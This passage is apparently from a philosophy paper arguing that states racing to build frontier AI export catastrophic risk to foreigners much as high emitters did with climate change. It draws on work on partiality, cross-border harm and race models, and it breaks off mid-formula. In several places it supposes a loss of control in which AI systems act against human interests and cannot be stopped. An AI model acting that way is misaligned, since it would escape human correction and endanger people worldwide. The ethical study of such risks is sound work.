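# Climate Emissions and the AI Race: The Ethics of Exporting Risk to Foreigners

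## The comparison between emissions and the AI race

Some countries grew rich by burning coal, oil and gas for two centuries, and the resulting warming affects everyone, including people whose own countries burned very little. Philosophers and diplomats have argued for decades over what the rich countries owe the rest for this. A newer and much smaller discussion concerns artificial intelligence (AI). In the AI race, states, above all the United States and China, are competing to be first to develop more capable AI, and are giving up some caution to do so. Many researchers think the systems this race eventually produces could do great damage far outside the countries that build them. A country exports risk when it gains from an activity while a disproportionate share of the possible harm falls on people in other countries. If these researchers are right, the racing states may be exporting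 risk as the big emitters did before them.

### The two cases

Carbon dioxide from a power station in Ohio spreads through the whole atmosphere within a year or two, so its warming effect would be much the same if the power station were anywhere else. A good part of the gas stays in the air for centuries. Countries have contributed very unequally. Jones (2023), in *Beyond ‘Error and Terror’*, a chapter on global justice and catastrophic risk, reports that from 1751 to 2017 the United States produced around 25% of all carbon dioxide emissions, the European Union and the United Kingdom another 22%, China 12.7%, and India, Africa and South America about 3% each. Emissions from 1990 to 2015 were as large as those from 1751 to 1989, and by 1990 governments had set up the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) to advise them on the problem.

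International law already recognises a version of the moral complaint. The UN Framework Convention on Climate Change of 1992 contains a principle of "common but differentiated responsibilities", under which every state has duties and the developed states take the lead. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set binding targets for the industrialised countries only. That division became harder to justify as the economies and emissions of China, Brazil and South Africa grew. The Paris Agreement of 2015 requires pledges from all parties and distinguishes less sharply between rich and poor countries.

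Frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, comes mainly from the United States and China. American companies produced 50 notable models in 2025 and Chinese companies 30, and China's count had doubled in a year, The Next Web (2026) reported from Stanford University's annual AI Index. In March 2026 the best American model led the best Chinese one by 2.7%, according to Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* (2026). *Dror Poleg’s Data Dashboard*, which charts data from the research group Epoch AI, showed in August 2026 that the two countries had nearly all the estimated computation used to train frontier models. Private investment in AI came to $285.9 billion in the United States in 2025 and $12.4 billion in China. Comparing private investment alone overstates the American lead, presumably because much of the Chinese money comes from the state. Chatham House, the London policy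 institute, put China's AI investment on course for $98 billion that year.

Chatham House describes a "race for supremacy" between the United States and China. The prize is artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can, and a national advantage that no rival could match. In 2025 the US administration published its AI Action Plan, *Winning the Race*, which Chatham House says aims to shield the industry from hard regulation. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) defines racing as a policy of national self-interest, in which a state should hurry and avoid slowing its own developers with rules, on the view that its security and prosperity depend on who builds AGI first. Most developing countries have no frontier AI and rely on the United States or China for the technology.

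Warnings about AI focus mainly on misuse and loss of control. In misuse, people use a capable system to cause mass harm, for instance by getting its help with a biological weapon. In loss of control, AI systems act against human interests and people can no longer correct or stop them. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2023 statement from the Center for AI Safety that ranks the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, and stresses how many of the leading experts who signed it work outside the industry. Hattiangadi, Dubhashi and colleagues (2026), in *Good News and Bad News About AGI and Climate Change*, instead call the claims of an imminent AGI apocalypse spurious and see a bigger threat in the reckless expansion of computing that the race drives. If they are right about the apocalypse, a large part of the comparison with emissions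 fails, because states in the race would not be imposing that risk on foreigners.

Their article also concerns a different link between AI and climate. Data centres use a great deal of electricity, and generating it emits carbon dioxide. This is a real but separate question. A tonne of carbon dioxide from a data centre warms the planet as much as a tonne from a steelworks, so the ordinary arguments about emissions cover it without an analogy. The comparison here is about the harm that AI systems themselves might do.

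### The argument in four steps

Put as premises and a conclusion, the argument runs:

1. A state may favour its own citizens when it hands out benefits, but it may not enrich them by seriously endangering foreigners.
2. High-emitting states have enriched their citizens by seriously endangering foreigners.
3. States that race to build advanced AI do the same, in the respects that matter morally.
4. So racing states act wrongly, and they owe duties similar to those of the high emitters.

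This is a reconstruction. Writers on AI have supplied parts of it, but none who compare AI with climate change seems to have combined them in this way.

Most people accept the distinction in premise 1 in ordinary cases. For example, a government may give a new vaccine to its own citizens first, but it may not test the vaccine on a neighbouring population without asking. Premise 2 is partly a factual claim and partly a judgement, because emitters have defences. For a long time they did not know their emissions were harmful, and some of what they burned kept people warm and fed. Premise 3 raises the most difficulties, particularly in the phrase "in the respects that matter".

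If racing enriches citizens by seriously endangering foreigners, premise 1 is enough to show that it is wrong, without the emissions case. That case helps the argument in two other ways. First, it is a large, real case about which many people have already reached a verdict, so it gives some reason to think that the rule in premise 1 holds beyond hypothetical examples. Second, decades of work on emissions have addressed the duties in the second half of the conclusion: who has to pay, for what, and with what excuses.

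An argument from analogy starts with a case we can judge fairly confidently, identifies the features that explain that judgment, and applies the same judgment to another case that shares them. The comparison with emissions therefore depends on whether the features that made emitting wrong, if it was wrong, are also present in the AI race. The number of other similarities matters little. Power stations and data centres both contain hot machinery, for example, but this has no bearing on whether racing is wrong.

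A difference between the two cases is relevant if it involves one of those features. We can test whether a feature is relevant by changing it in the emissions case, holding the rest fixed, and checking whether the verdict changes. If the gases had been yellow, the verdict would be the same. But if the rich countries had asked the people of Bangladesh beforehand, and they had freely agreed in return for a share of the proceeds, most of the complaint would disappear. Consent is therefore relevant, and the analogy would fail if a critic could show that the rest of the world had agreed to the AI race. A relevant difference can also make racing look worse than emitting, for instance if the worst outcome of the race were harder to reverse.

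One seemingly serious difference between emissions and the AI race is who bears the harm. In the textbook case of an externality (a cost or benefit of an activity that falls on people who took no part in the decision), the factory owner gains and somebody downstream suffers. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models the AI race with a catastrophe that hits all the racers alike. In the model, this shared risk does not slow them down, however large the loss would be. Each racer compares moving first with letting the other move first, and the loss from a catastrophe cancels out because it appears on both sides of the comparison.

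The analogy probably holds even though the racers share the danger. Emitters live on the warming planet too, and if the United States were as exposed as Bangladesh, it would still have endangered Bangladeshis for American gain. Similarly, a pedestrian can object to being endangered by a drunk driver who also risks his own life. But shared exposure does change what a critic of racing has to show. A danger spread evenly over the world's people still falls mostly on foreigners, and whether their share is disproportionate then depends on how much of the gain stays at home. The model also leaves room for this complaint, because its players are the racers, while the countries that are not racing bear the risk without making any choices in the model.

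Countries also have different roles in the two cases. China's share of past emissions is about half that of the United States, and the Kyoto Protocol grouped it with the developing countries, but it is one of the two countries in the AI race. The European Union is among the largest emitters but has few frontier AI companies. The analogy is between states' actions, so even if it holds, we cannot infer what a country owes over AI from its climate record.

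Most emissions come from power companies, manufacturers and motorists rather than directly from states. In AI, Chatham House notes, private companies make the most important decisions everywhere outside China's state-directed laboratories. The premises are about what a state permits, promotes and profits from, and on that reading the role of private firms is a similarity between the cases.

As for the duties in the conclusion, climate ethics offers three main principles for sharing out the costs:

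- The polluter pays principle: those who caused a harm should bear the cost of preventing or repairing it.
- The beneficiary pays principle: those who gained from a harmful or unjust activity should bear its costs, even if they did not cause it.
- The ability to pay principle: those who can best afford the cost should bear it, whoever caused the problem.

These principles can require different parties to pay. A country that sells equipment to chip factories but trains no frontier models profits from the race without competing in it. The beneficiary pays principle plausibly applies to that country, while the polluter pays principle may not. The ability to pay principle does not depend on wrongdoing, so someone could reject the first half of the conclusion and still think that the United States owes the rest of the world something.

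### Who has made the comparison, and why

Most people who have compared climate change with AI were looking for institutions to copy. In *Will AI be the risk we chose not to see?*, for example, Chatonsky (2026), a company director who invests in Australian AI firms, contrasts the IPCC, the Paris Agreement and compulsory climate disclosures with the few underfunded safety institutes and voluntary promises that address loss of control of AI. Chatonsky proposes an intergovernmental panel for AI, independent of the laboratories and of any single government, that would publish a new assessment perhaps every six months. On an online forum, a writer with a background in climate governance argues that governments act too late if they wait until the harm is undeniable, and that they may have only years to act on AI, compared with decades for climate change.

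Lawyers have also borrowed from the environmental field. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) applies the precautionary principle, familiar from environmental law, to argue that states must regulate AI before the science is conclusive. In *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, Tran (2026) looks for ways to compensate people harmed by AI across borders, and considers environmental harm regimes as one model, alongside nuclear liability and vaccine injury schemes. Tran adds that few scholars want states to underwrite such compensation in full, except where governments are deeply involved in the risky activity or benefit directly from it. A state racing to develop AI seems to fit that exception, though Tran does not say so.

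In *Can Apparent Bystanders Distinctively Shape an Outcome?*, Abungu, Malonza and Adan (2023) argue that countries such as India and Singapore, which look like bystanders to AI development, could influence whether it ends in catastrophe. Some of their reasons are technical. Such countries may host data centres, supply the human feedback that developers use in training, or adapt openly released models into riskier ones. Their diplomatic reason draws on the 2015 Paris climate talks, where India insisted that developing countries needed room to grow within the remaining carbon budget and that rich countries should make deeper cuts, partly because of their historical responsibility. The final agreement restated the principle of differentiated responsibilities, which Abungu and colleagues attribute in large part to India's pressure.

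They treat this as evidence of influence and don't use it to argue that racing is morally wrong. They also suggest that developing countries might come to see highly capable AI as essential to their growth, much as they once saw fossil fuels, and might then press for looser rules. That would complicate a moral case against racing, because people who want the product are in a weaker position to complain about the risk than people who don't, although wanting the product doesn't amount to agreeing to the danger.

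Jones comes closest to addressing the question of justice. She argues that scholars of global catastrophic risk tend to treat climate change as a coordination failure, the sum of small choices by everyone in the world, and so lose sight of which countries caused it and which suffer from it. The same objection applies to Chatonsky's article, which describes humanity as a whole running an experiment on itself. Jones wants researchers to ask how producing such risks is linked to global injustice, whom each risk affects most, and who gains and loses from the policies meant to reduce it. She lists AI among the areas that still need this work.

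A few others have begun the comparison from the AI side. A forum post explaining why its author signed a public call for a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, makes the distributive complaint most plainly: all of humanity would share the risks, while the benefits would go mainly to the United States or China. The post does not mention climate change. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) counts catastrophic risk among the costs that firms leave out of their decisions to release and scale up their systems. It says this risk resembles environmental risk "in some narrow ways", chiefly that the harm may be irreversible. The paper's complaint is about firms and prices, and it does not discuss what one country does to another.

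Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology*, give five arguments that everyone in the world has a claim to benefit from advanced technology. They also list arguments they had no room to develop. One, which they state in a single sentence, is that new technologies expose people everywhere to risk, and that those people may be owed compensation for it. This would give the racing states a reason to pay even if no disaster ever came.

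## Favouring compatriots and harming foreigners

Under the first premise of the argument, a state may favour its own citizens when it hands out benefits, but it may not enrich them by seriously endangering foreigners. Philosophers use the term "special obligations to compatriots" for duties that a state owes only to its own citizens, such as paying their pensions or schooling their children. Someone who accepts these obligations might still doubt the second half of the premise. They might argue that if a government may give more weight to a citizen's interests than to a foreigner's when it spends money, it may also do so when it decides how much smoke can drift across the border.

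Suppose a government gives each citizen ten times the weight of a foreigner in everything it does. It would save one citizen with money that could have saved nine people abroad, and most people accept that or something like it. But the same weights would also let it kill nine foreigners to save one citizen, say by taking their organs, which hardly anyone accepts. Even with equal weights, it could kill one foreigner to save nine citizens, and most people think that is wrong too. The limit on harming therefore can't depend only on how much a foreigner counts, so an argument for helping compatriots first doesn't by itself justify harming foreigners.

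### What a state may do to its own people

In some matters a state must be more careful with foreigners than with its own citizens. *What Is So Special about Our Fellow Countrymen?* (1988), by the political philosopher Robert Goodin, collects examples from domestic public law and customary international law, which he treats as a rough record of settled moral opinion. A government may take a citizen's property for public use if it pays compensation, but it may not do the same to a foreigner. If Britain needs a ship to supply troops in the South Atlantic, it may requisition a British one lying in Dutch waters but not, short of an extreme emergency, a Dutch one lying in British waters. Britain may conscript and tax its citizens who live abroad, but it may not conscript foreigners even if they live in Britain.

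Other examples are closer to emissions. A state may dam a river that lies wholly inside its territory, even if this harms citizens downstream, and it may allow a factory to emit fumes that damage citizens' health or property. It may not do either if the river or fumes cross a border. Lawyers now call the general duty not to cause such cross-border harm the no-harm rule. American law at the time capped the liability of a civilian nuclear operator at $560 million. Goodin notes that if an accident at the Fermi reactor in Detroit had spread pollution into Canada, the cap would not have applied under international law to damages owed to Canadians.

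These examples don't fit the common idea that a special relationship magnifies the duties we have to everyone, because the legal duty not to poison people's air is weaker towards compatriots. They fit better with the idea of a country as a mutual-benefit society, whose members accept burdens in return for benefits, while outsiders can demand only to be left alone. But Goodin points out that such a society would have to admit any guest worker who contributed more than he took out, and would exclude people with severe disabilities who will never do so. Real states often refuse full membership to such guest workers and grant it to disabled citizens, and most of us think they are right to include the disabled citizens.

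Goodin's own explanation is that special duties are general duties assigned to particular people. Suppose hundreds of people on a beach see a swimmer in trouble. They all have a duty to help, but if they all rush in they may drown one another, so it is better to appoint a lifeguard. Hospitals assign each patient to a particular doctor for similar reasons. Goodin argues that national borders similarly assign each person to a state, and that the resulting duties get all their moral force from the general duties everyone has to everyone.

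If he is right, partiality towards compatriots does not permit a state to harm foreigners, because the purpose of dividing responsibility among states is to protect everyone. Similarly, a lifeguard assigned to the north end of a beach may leave the south end to her colleague, but she may not harm the swimmers there to help her own.

The arrangement allows states to press their own citizens' claims only if everyone else has a competent protector too. All states share responsibility for anyone who does not. Goodin has refugees in mind and does not discuss AI. But the government of a small country can do very little about a loss of control over AI that begins in a data centre in California, even if it polices its roads and vaccinates its children well. Its citizens seem to have no effective protector against that danger, and on this theory the United States could not excuse itself by saying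 that they were somebody else's responsibility.

Both parts of this case have weaknesses. Governments may have agreed to keep fumes from crossing borders to protect their sovereignty, not because anyone had thought hard about what we owe foreigners, so the law is imperfect evidence of moral opinion. Some of the examples are also out of date, since human rights law now limits what a state may do to its own people. And deriving special duties from general ones does not establish how strict the general duty not to harm is. If harming a few foreigners made the worldwide system of protection work better, Goodin's model would not forbid it without some further reason.

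In a paper on risks that cross borders, Jeff Haines gives a more direct reason for treating foreigners with greater care. Most of what people do puts others at some risk. A driver whose car meets the emission standards still harms her compatriots a little without asking them. Haines thinks she can presume their consent if they would rationally prefer a world in which everyone may drive under the same rules, and if their society has adequate means of regulating the risk, compensating people who suffer from it and representing them when it makes the rules. A poor farmer in Bangladesh shares no such institutions with the countries whose emissions threaten his land, and he would plausibly prefer a world that had never industrialised on this scale. So those countries can't presume his consent, and emitting without it is harder to justify.

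According to Haines, a country that imposes such risks must stop, get consent or bring the people it endangers under shared institutions, either by building global ones or by letting those people immigrate. Australia, for example, would owe Bangladeshis a right to immigrate. A similar contrast between citizens and foreigners holds for AI. An American who dislikes the AI race can vote against it and claim American welfare if she loses her job because of it, but a Kenyan can do neither. Hypothetical consent is admittedly weak, and American institutions may not regulate AI well enough to support it even among Americans. In that case the American would have a complaint too, but the Kenyan's complaint would be just as strong.

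### Why ties to compatriots don't cancel duties to others

In *The bounds of nationalism*, the philosopher Thomas Pogge (1996) distinguishes two priorities that people often confuse. Under common nationalism, citizens and governments may care more about the survival and flourishing of their own country than about those of other countries. Lofty nationalism gives priority to justice at home and to wrongs that compatriots suffer. Pogge argues that both are limited in scope and that neither justifies existing international inequalities.

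The limit comes from a ranking of duties that he takes to be common sense. The duty not to harm others unduly ranks highest and is the same towards everyone. Duties to protect people from harm and wrongdoing rank lower, and are strongest towards close family, weaker towards compatriots and weakest towards unrelated foreigners. Ties to compatriots can therefore increase what we owe them, but cannot reduce what we owe everyone else. Similarly, a man who promises to pay his brother's rent takes on a special duty to his brother, but doesn't acquire a right to take the money from a neighbour.

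This supports the first premise more firmly than the assignment of duties between states does, since it doesn't depend on how well any worldwide scheme is working. But it depends heavily on what counts as "harm". Pogge also attacks explanatory nationalism, his term for blaming a country's poverty entirely on its own bad institutions and corrupt rulers. People could easily make a similar mistake when arguing about AI. If attackers used an American model to shut down hospitals in a poor country, someone could blame that country's neglected computer security, and might be partly right. But the people who built and released the model could still have had a part in the harm.

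### Moving the dangerous work abroad

Henry Shue's "Exporting Hazards" (1981) discusses firms that move dangerous production to countries with weaker protection for workers. Asbestos, which causes cancer and fatal lung disease, is the standard example. Multinational Monitor (1978) reported that from 1970 to 1976, American imports of asbestos textiles from countries that regulated the industry stayed at around 3 million pounds a year, while imports from Mexico, Taiwan and Brazil rose to nearly 4.5 million. In 1973 the Pennsylvania firm Amatex closed a yarn mill it had opened six years earlier. It already had a plant just across the Mexican border from Arizona, and owned another across from El Paso. In 1975 it imported about 2 million pounds of asbestos textiles from these plants, roughly a quarter of all American imports.

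Shue's central point is that such a firm harms people rather than just declining to help them. It may have had no duty to create jobs in Mexico, but once it runs a mill there, it lowers its costs in ways that damage other people's bodies. Even a moral outlook that requires no charity towards foreigners forbids this.

The usual defence is that the workers gain on balance, because a dangerous job is better than none. Shue denies that providing benefits entitles anyone to inflict serious bodily harm. The defence also favours the firm by comparing the dangerous job only with no job, when the firm could have opened the same mill with proper dust control.

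A worker who has never heard what asbestos fibres do to lungs over twenty years has not agreed to that risk, even if, as defenders also say, he agreed to the job. If his alternative is hunger, his signature is weak evidence of what he finds acceptable. The host government's permission for the factory is not enough either. A government may bargain over taxes and land, but it may not trade away its citizens' physical safety for investment.

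Firms can also argue that if they pay for safety, they will lose to rivals who don't. But Castleman (2016) recounts that after the 1984 chemical disaster at Bhopal, India, leading corporations announced that they applied uniform standards of worker and environmental protection worldwide. They may not have met those standards, but they evidently did not think they had to claim that safety was unaffordable.

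In the AI race, unlike the asbestos trade, most of the work stays at home while the danger extends abroad, and this weakens some of the defences. A Mexican mill worker at least earned a wage and could, in principle, have refused the job, and his government could have refused the mill a permit. People endangered by an American or Chinese AI system have usually taken no job with the developer, and nobody has asked their governments for a permit. The defence from overall benefit carries over best, because foreigners do use AI and may gain a lot from it in medicine or education. But the right comparison is again not with having nothing, since they could get the same benefits, perhaps some years later, from AI developed more cautiously. It is fair to ask anyone who favours caution whether the delay would itself cause many deaths, and for some medical uses it might.

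### The case for national partiality

The philosopher David Miller, writing in 1988 in the same journal issue as Goodin, defends the view that we may owe our compatriots more than strangers simply because they are compatriots. He observes that governments introduce welfare measures for their own people without hesitation, and almost nobody finds this odd. Others have asked what feature of nations could justify this partiality. Hurka holds in *The justification of national partiality* that it is appropriate to care more about people to whom we have certain special relations. These relations exist in families and, he assumes, don't exist in races, so the question is how far they exist in nations.

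Common opinion is not a very safe guide to what we owe compatriots. Singer (2004) quotes the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick, who listed the people to whom "we should all agree" that we owe more kindness than others. The list includes parents, spouses, neighbours and fellow countrymen, and ends with "perhaps" members of our own race. That last item should make anyone cautious about the rest. But even if we accept the other items, the list only ranks claims to kindness. Miller's welfare example also concerns help that a state gives its citizens, and accepting it does not commit us to the view that the state may injure anyone else.

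A defender of partiality can also point to a mother who drives her daughter to a swimming lesson. She puts every pedestrian on the route at a small risk for her daughter's sake, without benefiting them. If that is acceptable, partiality seems to allow people to impose some risks on outsiders. Almost every national policy also has some effect abroad, so a rule against making foreigners worse off would forbid most of what governments do. For example, a central bank that raises interest rates makes it harder for foreign governments to repay debts in its currency, and a country that trains good engineers takes business from one that doesn't.

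The mother seems to be the easier case. A stranger driving someone else's daughter to the same lesson would also be permitted to impose the same risk, so the mother's love cannot explain why she is permitted to. A better explanation is that the risk is small, pedestrians are mostly free to drive too, and speed limits and compulsory insurance protect everyone on the road. These are close to the conditions Haines sets out.

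The point about national policy has more force, and the premise has to be qualified in response. Barry and Øverland, in *Are trade subsidies and tariffs killing the global poor?*, agree that governments routinely spend money on slight improvements to transport when the same money could save hundreds of lives if spent on clean water abroad, and that most people think this permissible. They distinguish between doing, allowing and enabling harm. A country does harm if it pollutes the sea and poisons the fish its neighbours eat, because an unbroken chain of events leads from its act to their deaths. It allows harm if it merely fails to rescue people, and enables harm if it removes or blocks something that would have saved them. They classify farm subsidies as enabling harm because subsidies shut poor farmers out of trade that could have lifted them out of poverty, but no such chain of events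 connects the subsidies to the farmers' deaths.

The distinction matters because enabling harm seems easier to justify than doing harm. Barry and Øverland imagine two poor countries, one where poverty kills 10,000 people a year and another where it kills 1,000. A subsidy to producers in the first would end the deaths there but double those in the second. They find it plausible that we should pay the subsidy, while very few people would say that we may kill 1,000 people to save 10,000. The same distinction applies to partiality. A citizen of the first country may well support the subsidy because it saves his own people, even though more people would die in the second, but he may not kill innocent people abroad to prevent a larger number of killings at home.

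It is also unclear what counts as harm. Barry (2014) observes that economic integration harms people if it leaves them worse off, but that this is incomplete without a baseline for comparison. Pogge's broad notion compares a policy with the best feasible alternative. On that notion, a rich country could be harming a poor one by signing a trade deal that reduced the poor country's annual deaths from poverty from 10,000 to 6,000, if another feasible deal would have reduced them to 2,000. Yet having no trade at all, with 10,000 deaths, would not count as harm. Barry and Øverland reasonably reject the idea that signing the first deal is anything like killing. For the first premise, it is safer to use a narrower notion, on which a state harms people only if it makes them clearly worse off than if it had left them alone.

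### A dam, a coal plant and a frontier model

If a dam on a river that crosses a border bursts and drowns people downstream, the state that built it has clearly done harm. If the dam holds back the river and crops downstream fail, the state has blocked water that would have saved them, which looks more like enabling harm than doing it. Yet Goodin says international law forbids diverting the river. This is probably because the farmers have a claim to their share of the water, whereas foreign exporters don't usually have a similar claim to a country's customers. So the premise has to cover taking away what belongs to others as well as injuring them directly. The premise still allows the state to sell cheap hydropower, even if that ruins a coal mine across the border.

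Burning coal is a simpler case, at least when the effects are large. The carbon dioxide warms the planet and helps to flood somebody's fields, through physical steps that nobody has to choose. Burning coal is therefore much more like the poisoned sea than the farm subsidy. Partiality alone can't excuse it, although a state may have other excuses, such as not having known about the harm or having no other way to keep people warm.

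Whether a state may favour its own people when a frontier model harms foreigners depends on the type of harm. If the model takes over the work of a call centre in Manila, the staff lose their jobs to a competitor, and a state may, within limits, favour its own industry in that kind of competition. If criminals use the model to help make a biological weapon, the developer has perhaps enabled the harm rather than done it, because the criminals chose to commit it. But enabling mass murder for commercial gain is much harder to justify than subsidising a domestic industry such as cotton.

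Loss of control is closer to the bursting dam. Once the system acts against human interests and no one can stop it, people can die without any human making a further choice. Even if the system itself chooses, its choices don't seem to break the chain of responsibility. A dog also chooses to bite, in some sense, and we still hold the owner responsible if he bred it to be strong and let it out without knowing whether he could call it back.

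A state that leaves frontier models to private companies is in the same position as the state in Goodin's example that lets a factory's fumes cross the border. It also cannot excuse itself on the grounds that its own citizens share the danger. International law requires a state to give foreigners on its territory a minimum standard of protection, and commentators Goodin quotes add that it is "no excuse" if the state gives its own subjects none. That rule concerns foreigners inside the country, but the reasoning seems to extend to people abroad.

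The premise consistent with these cases is narrower than a ban on making foreigners worse off. A state may not do foreigners serious physical harm, or take what they have a claim to, for its citizens' gain, and it may not let its companies do so. The exception is where the foreigners have agreed, or where they share institutions with the state that regulate the danger, compensate the victims and give them a say. If imposing a risk can be wrong before any harm occurs, the same rule applies to exposing foreigners to a substantial chance of such harm. A state may still put its own people first when it hands out benefits, competes for markets or causes minor side effects. The premise probably holds in a weaker form for cases like misuse, where a state makes possible a disaster that someone else chooses to bring about, but how much weaker is hard to say.

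## Who gains and who is exposed

To tell whether a state is exporting risk, we need to know who gains from an activity and who it endangers. Researchers know a fair amount about both for emissions, but for AI we mostly have to guess. Loss of control, the worst danger from AI, would kill the people who took the risk along with everyone else.

### Emissions and heat

Evans (2026), in *World's biggest historic polluter*, estimates that the United States has emitted 542 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide since 1850, out of 2,651 billion for all of humanity. China follows with 336 billion and Russia with 185 billion. The American share, about a fifth, is lower than the quarter that Jones reports, at least partly because Evans also counts carbon from cleared forests and other changes in land use. Per current resident, America's past emissions are around 7 times China's and 25 times India's. The 133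 countries that have emitted the least have more than 3 billion people, but together they have emitted less than the United States.

Countries' shares of emissions depend on the measure. The Center for Global Development, a think tank, attributes about half of all greenhouse gas emissions since 1850 to developed countries, but a much smaller share of emissions since 1990. China now produces 32% of the world's annual carbon dioxide from fossil fuels and the United States 13%, according to *Global carbon budget*, from CSIRO, Australia's national science agency.

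The damage is distributed very differently. In *Human Health*, Grover-Kopec, Carleton and Greenstone (2026) project deaths from heat and cold around 2050 if the world stays on course for about 3°C of warming by 2100. Compared with the first decade of this century, they expect about 391,000 more deaths a year in lower-income countries and 39,000 more in higher-income ones, although the two groups will have roughly equal populations.

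Poor countries are more exposed partly because they tend to be hot already. Extreme cold and extreme heat both strain the heart and kill people. Warming removes some of a cold country's coldest days, so Scandinavian countries can expect over 70 fewer deaths a year per 100,000 people. Niger and Burkina Faso have few cold days, and the extra hot days there add more than 60 deaths a year per 100,000 people, a higher death rate than malaria now causes in Africa.

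Wealth explains much of the rest. Djibouti and Kuwait have similar climates, but Djibouti faces a projected 55 additional deaths per 100,000 people and Kuwait 25, largely because Kuwait is richer. The Climate Impact Lab, which produced these projections, found in a separate report on energy that many of the worst-hit regions don't have enough electricity for air conditioning. The projections already assume that poor countries will grow richer. Without economic growth, there would be seven times as many deaths.

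Most of the people who will die from the heat are not the people who burned the fuel, but heavy emitters are harmed too. China is among the 25 countries with the worst-affected regions, and in the United States warming increases deaths in the south while reducing them in the north. Heavy emitters also lose a lot of money. Stanford University's *Past greenhouse gas emissions will cost global economy trillions* (2026) reports that American emissions since 1990 have done more than $10 trillion of damage, nearly $3 trillion of it in the United States. The American share is large in dollars because a rich country has more output to lose, but poor countries lose a much greater percentage of their national output.

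### Harms from AI that fall unevenly

Some of the harms people expect from AI would also hit poor countries hardest. *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI* (Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues, 2024) begins with jobs. Many poor countries have tried to grow by selling cheap labour to richer ones, in factories and more recently in call centres and IT services. If software can do a telemarketer's job for less than her wage, the foreign company that hired her can automate the work at home and stop sending wages abroad. Better robots might later replace factory workers in the same way. Rich countries would lose jobs too, but they don't rely on cheap labour for their place in world trade. They and China also build the most advanced models, so they are likely to collect most of the gains.

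This is a fairly weak moral complaint, because a state may generally let its companies compete for business even when foreigners lose by it. But this competition also concentrates the gains from AI in the countries that are racing, which affects how we should think about the dangers everyone shares.

Cyberattacks are a clearer case of harm. An AI tool that finds software flaws costs attackers almost nothing to copy, while defenders need people to install the repairs in every hospital, bank and power company. A country with few such people would stay exposed for longer. But rich countries do more online and have more worth stealing, so they might not suffer less in total. Poor countries are probably at the clearest disadvantage after an attack, when they have less money and expertise to get hospitals running again.

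Tombe and Kilungu (2026), in *Priorities for Africa*, argue that Africa, with 2% of the world's data centres, gets more of AI's risks than its rewards, and that weak institutions make this worse. Their examples include the use of military drones in Libya, Ethiopia and Sudan, and Kenya's 2024 protests against a tax bill, when networks of pro-government accounts posted AI-generated pictures of demonstrators with Russian flags to suggest foreign meddling. These harms are real, but it is hard to blame the AI race for them. The Ethiopian drones were Turkish, and the Kenyan accounts used publicly available tools. A slower race between the United States and China would probably have changed little in Ethiopia or Kenya.

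Nuclear war is one danger of an AI race that might well fall hardest on the racers, since American and Chinese cities would be the most likely targets, though other countries would suffer too. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* describes how a race could help start such a war. Military AI would leave commanders less time to decide in a crisis, and a weaker state might hand its launch decisions to a machine. A state might also strike first if it feared that its rival's AI could find its submarines and missile launchers.

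### A danger the racers share

Loss of control fits none of these patterns. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) calls it a "public cost" because it threatens the developer and its rival alike. Wealth protects people from heat and, to some extent, from hackers, but it would do little against AI systems that nobody can stop. No country would gain from loss of control as Scandinavia may gain from milder winters.

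A critic could say that the analogy with emissions fails where the stakes are highest. Emissions seem unfair because people in Niger suffer heat caused by generating electricity for people in Ohio. A government that races to build AI puts people in both places in the same danger, so it treats foreigners no worse than its own citizens. We also tend to trust people more when they share the danger; for example, most of us would rather fly with a pilot on board than with one who steers the plane from an office.

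The critic can add that shared danger gives a racer a selfish reason to be careful. Roussel and colleagues examine this with a model in which two states each choose between racing and pausing, and racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. They set the value of a safe win at 1 and ask how harmful losing control must be to a state, on the same scale, before it would pause out of self-interest. If the harm is great enough, both states pause. If it is small and the two are almost level, both race, even if they think this will probably end in ruin. At some levels of harm in between, each state would pause if it could trust the other to pause too. At others, the leader pauses while the laggard races on.

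This result is more hopeful than the one in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, where the shared loss cancels out of each racer's decision and so doesn't slow anyone down. The results seem to differ because a state in Roussel and colleagues' model can make a catastrophe less likely by pausing.

If they are right, self-interest gives the rest of the world some protection, but only by accident, because a self-interested state holds back only to avoid harm to itself. The U.S. Census Bureau's *World Population Day* (2026) puts the population of the United States at 342.6 million and the world's at 8.2 billion. If a catastrophe killed everyone, the total death toll would therefore be about 24 times the number of American deaths. It would be about 6 times the number of Chinese deaths, given the Japanese research centre JIRCAS's figure of 1.41 billion for China's population. Roussel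 and colleagues leave other countries out of their model and don't make this calculation, but a state could easily find racing worthwhile only because it ignores foreign deaths.

### When a shared danger is exported

But counting foreigners also adds their benefits, which might balance the extra deaths. A simple model can show when. Suppose a state is considering a policy, such as racing, that raises the chance of a global catastrophe by $p$. The state has $N$ citizens, the world has $M$ people, and each person loses $d$ if the catastrophe happens. The policy brings benefits of $B_{\text{home}}$ to the citizens and $B_{\text{world}}$ to everyone, citizens included.

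The citizens' expected loss is $pdN$. A state that counts only its citizens accepts the policy as long as their benefits are at least as large as this loss, so the highest risk it accepts is

$$p_{\text{home}} = \frac{B_{\text{home}}}{dN}.$$

For a state that counts everyone equally, the expected loss is $pdM$ and the highest acceptable risk is

$$p_{\text{world}} = \frac{B_{\text{world}}}{dM}.$$

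$B_{\text{home}}/N$ is the average benefit per citizen, and $B_{\text{world}}/M$ is the average benefit per person in the world. If the two averages are equal, the limits are the same, and a selfish government takes the same risks as an impartial one. Foreigners would still make up most of the dead, but they would also have had their share of the gains.

If the benefits of a faster race go mostly to one country, a government that counts only its own citizens will accept more risk than an impartial one. Suppose a faster race is worth $10,000 to each American and $1,000 to the average person in the world, and a catastrophe would cost each person the equivalent of $5 million. An American government that counted only Americans would accept an added risk of catastrophe of up to 0.2%, while an impartial one would accept up to 0.02%. A race that added a 0.1% risk would therefore be acceptable to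 the first government but not to the second.

These figures are made up, and nobody knows the real ones. But we can compare the two limits without knowing $d$, because it drops out when we divide one by the other:

$$\frac{p_{\text{home}}}{p_{\text{world}}} = \frac{B_{\text{home}}/B_{\text{world}}}{N/M}.$$

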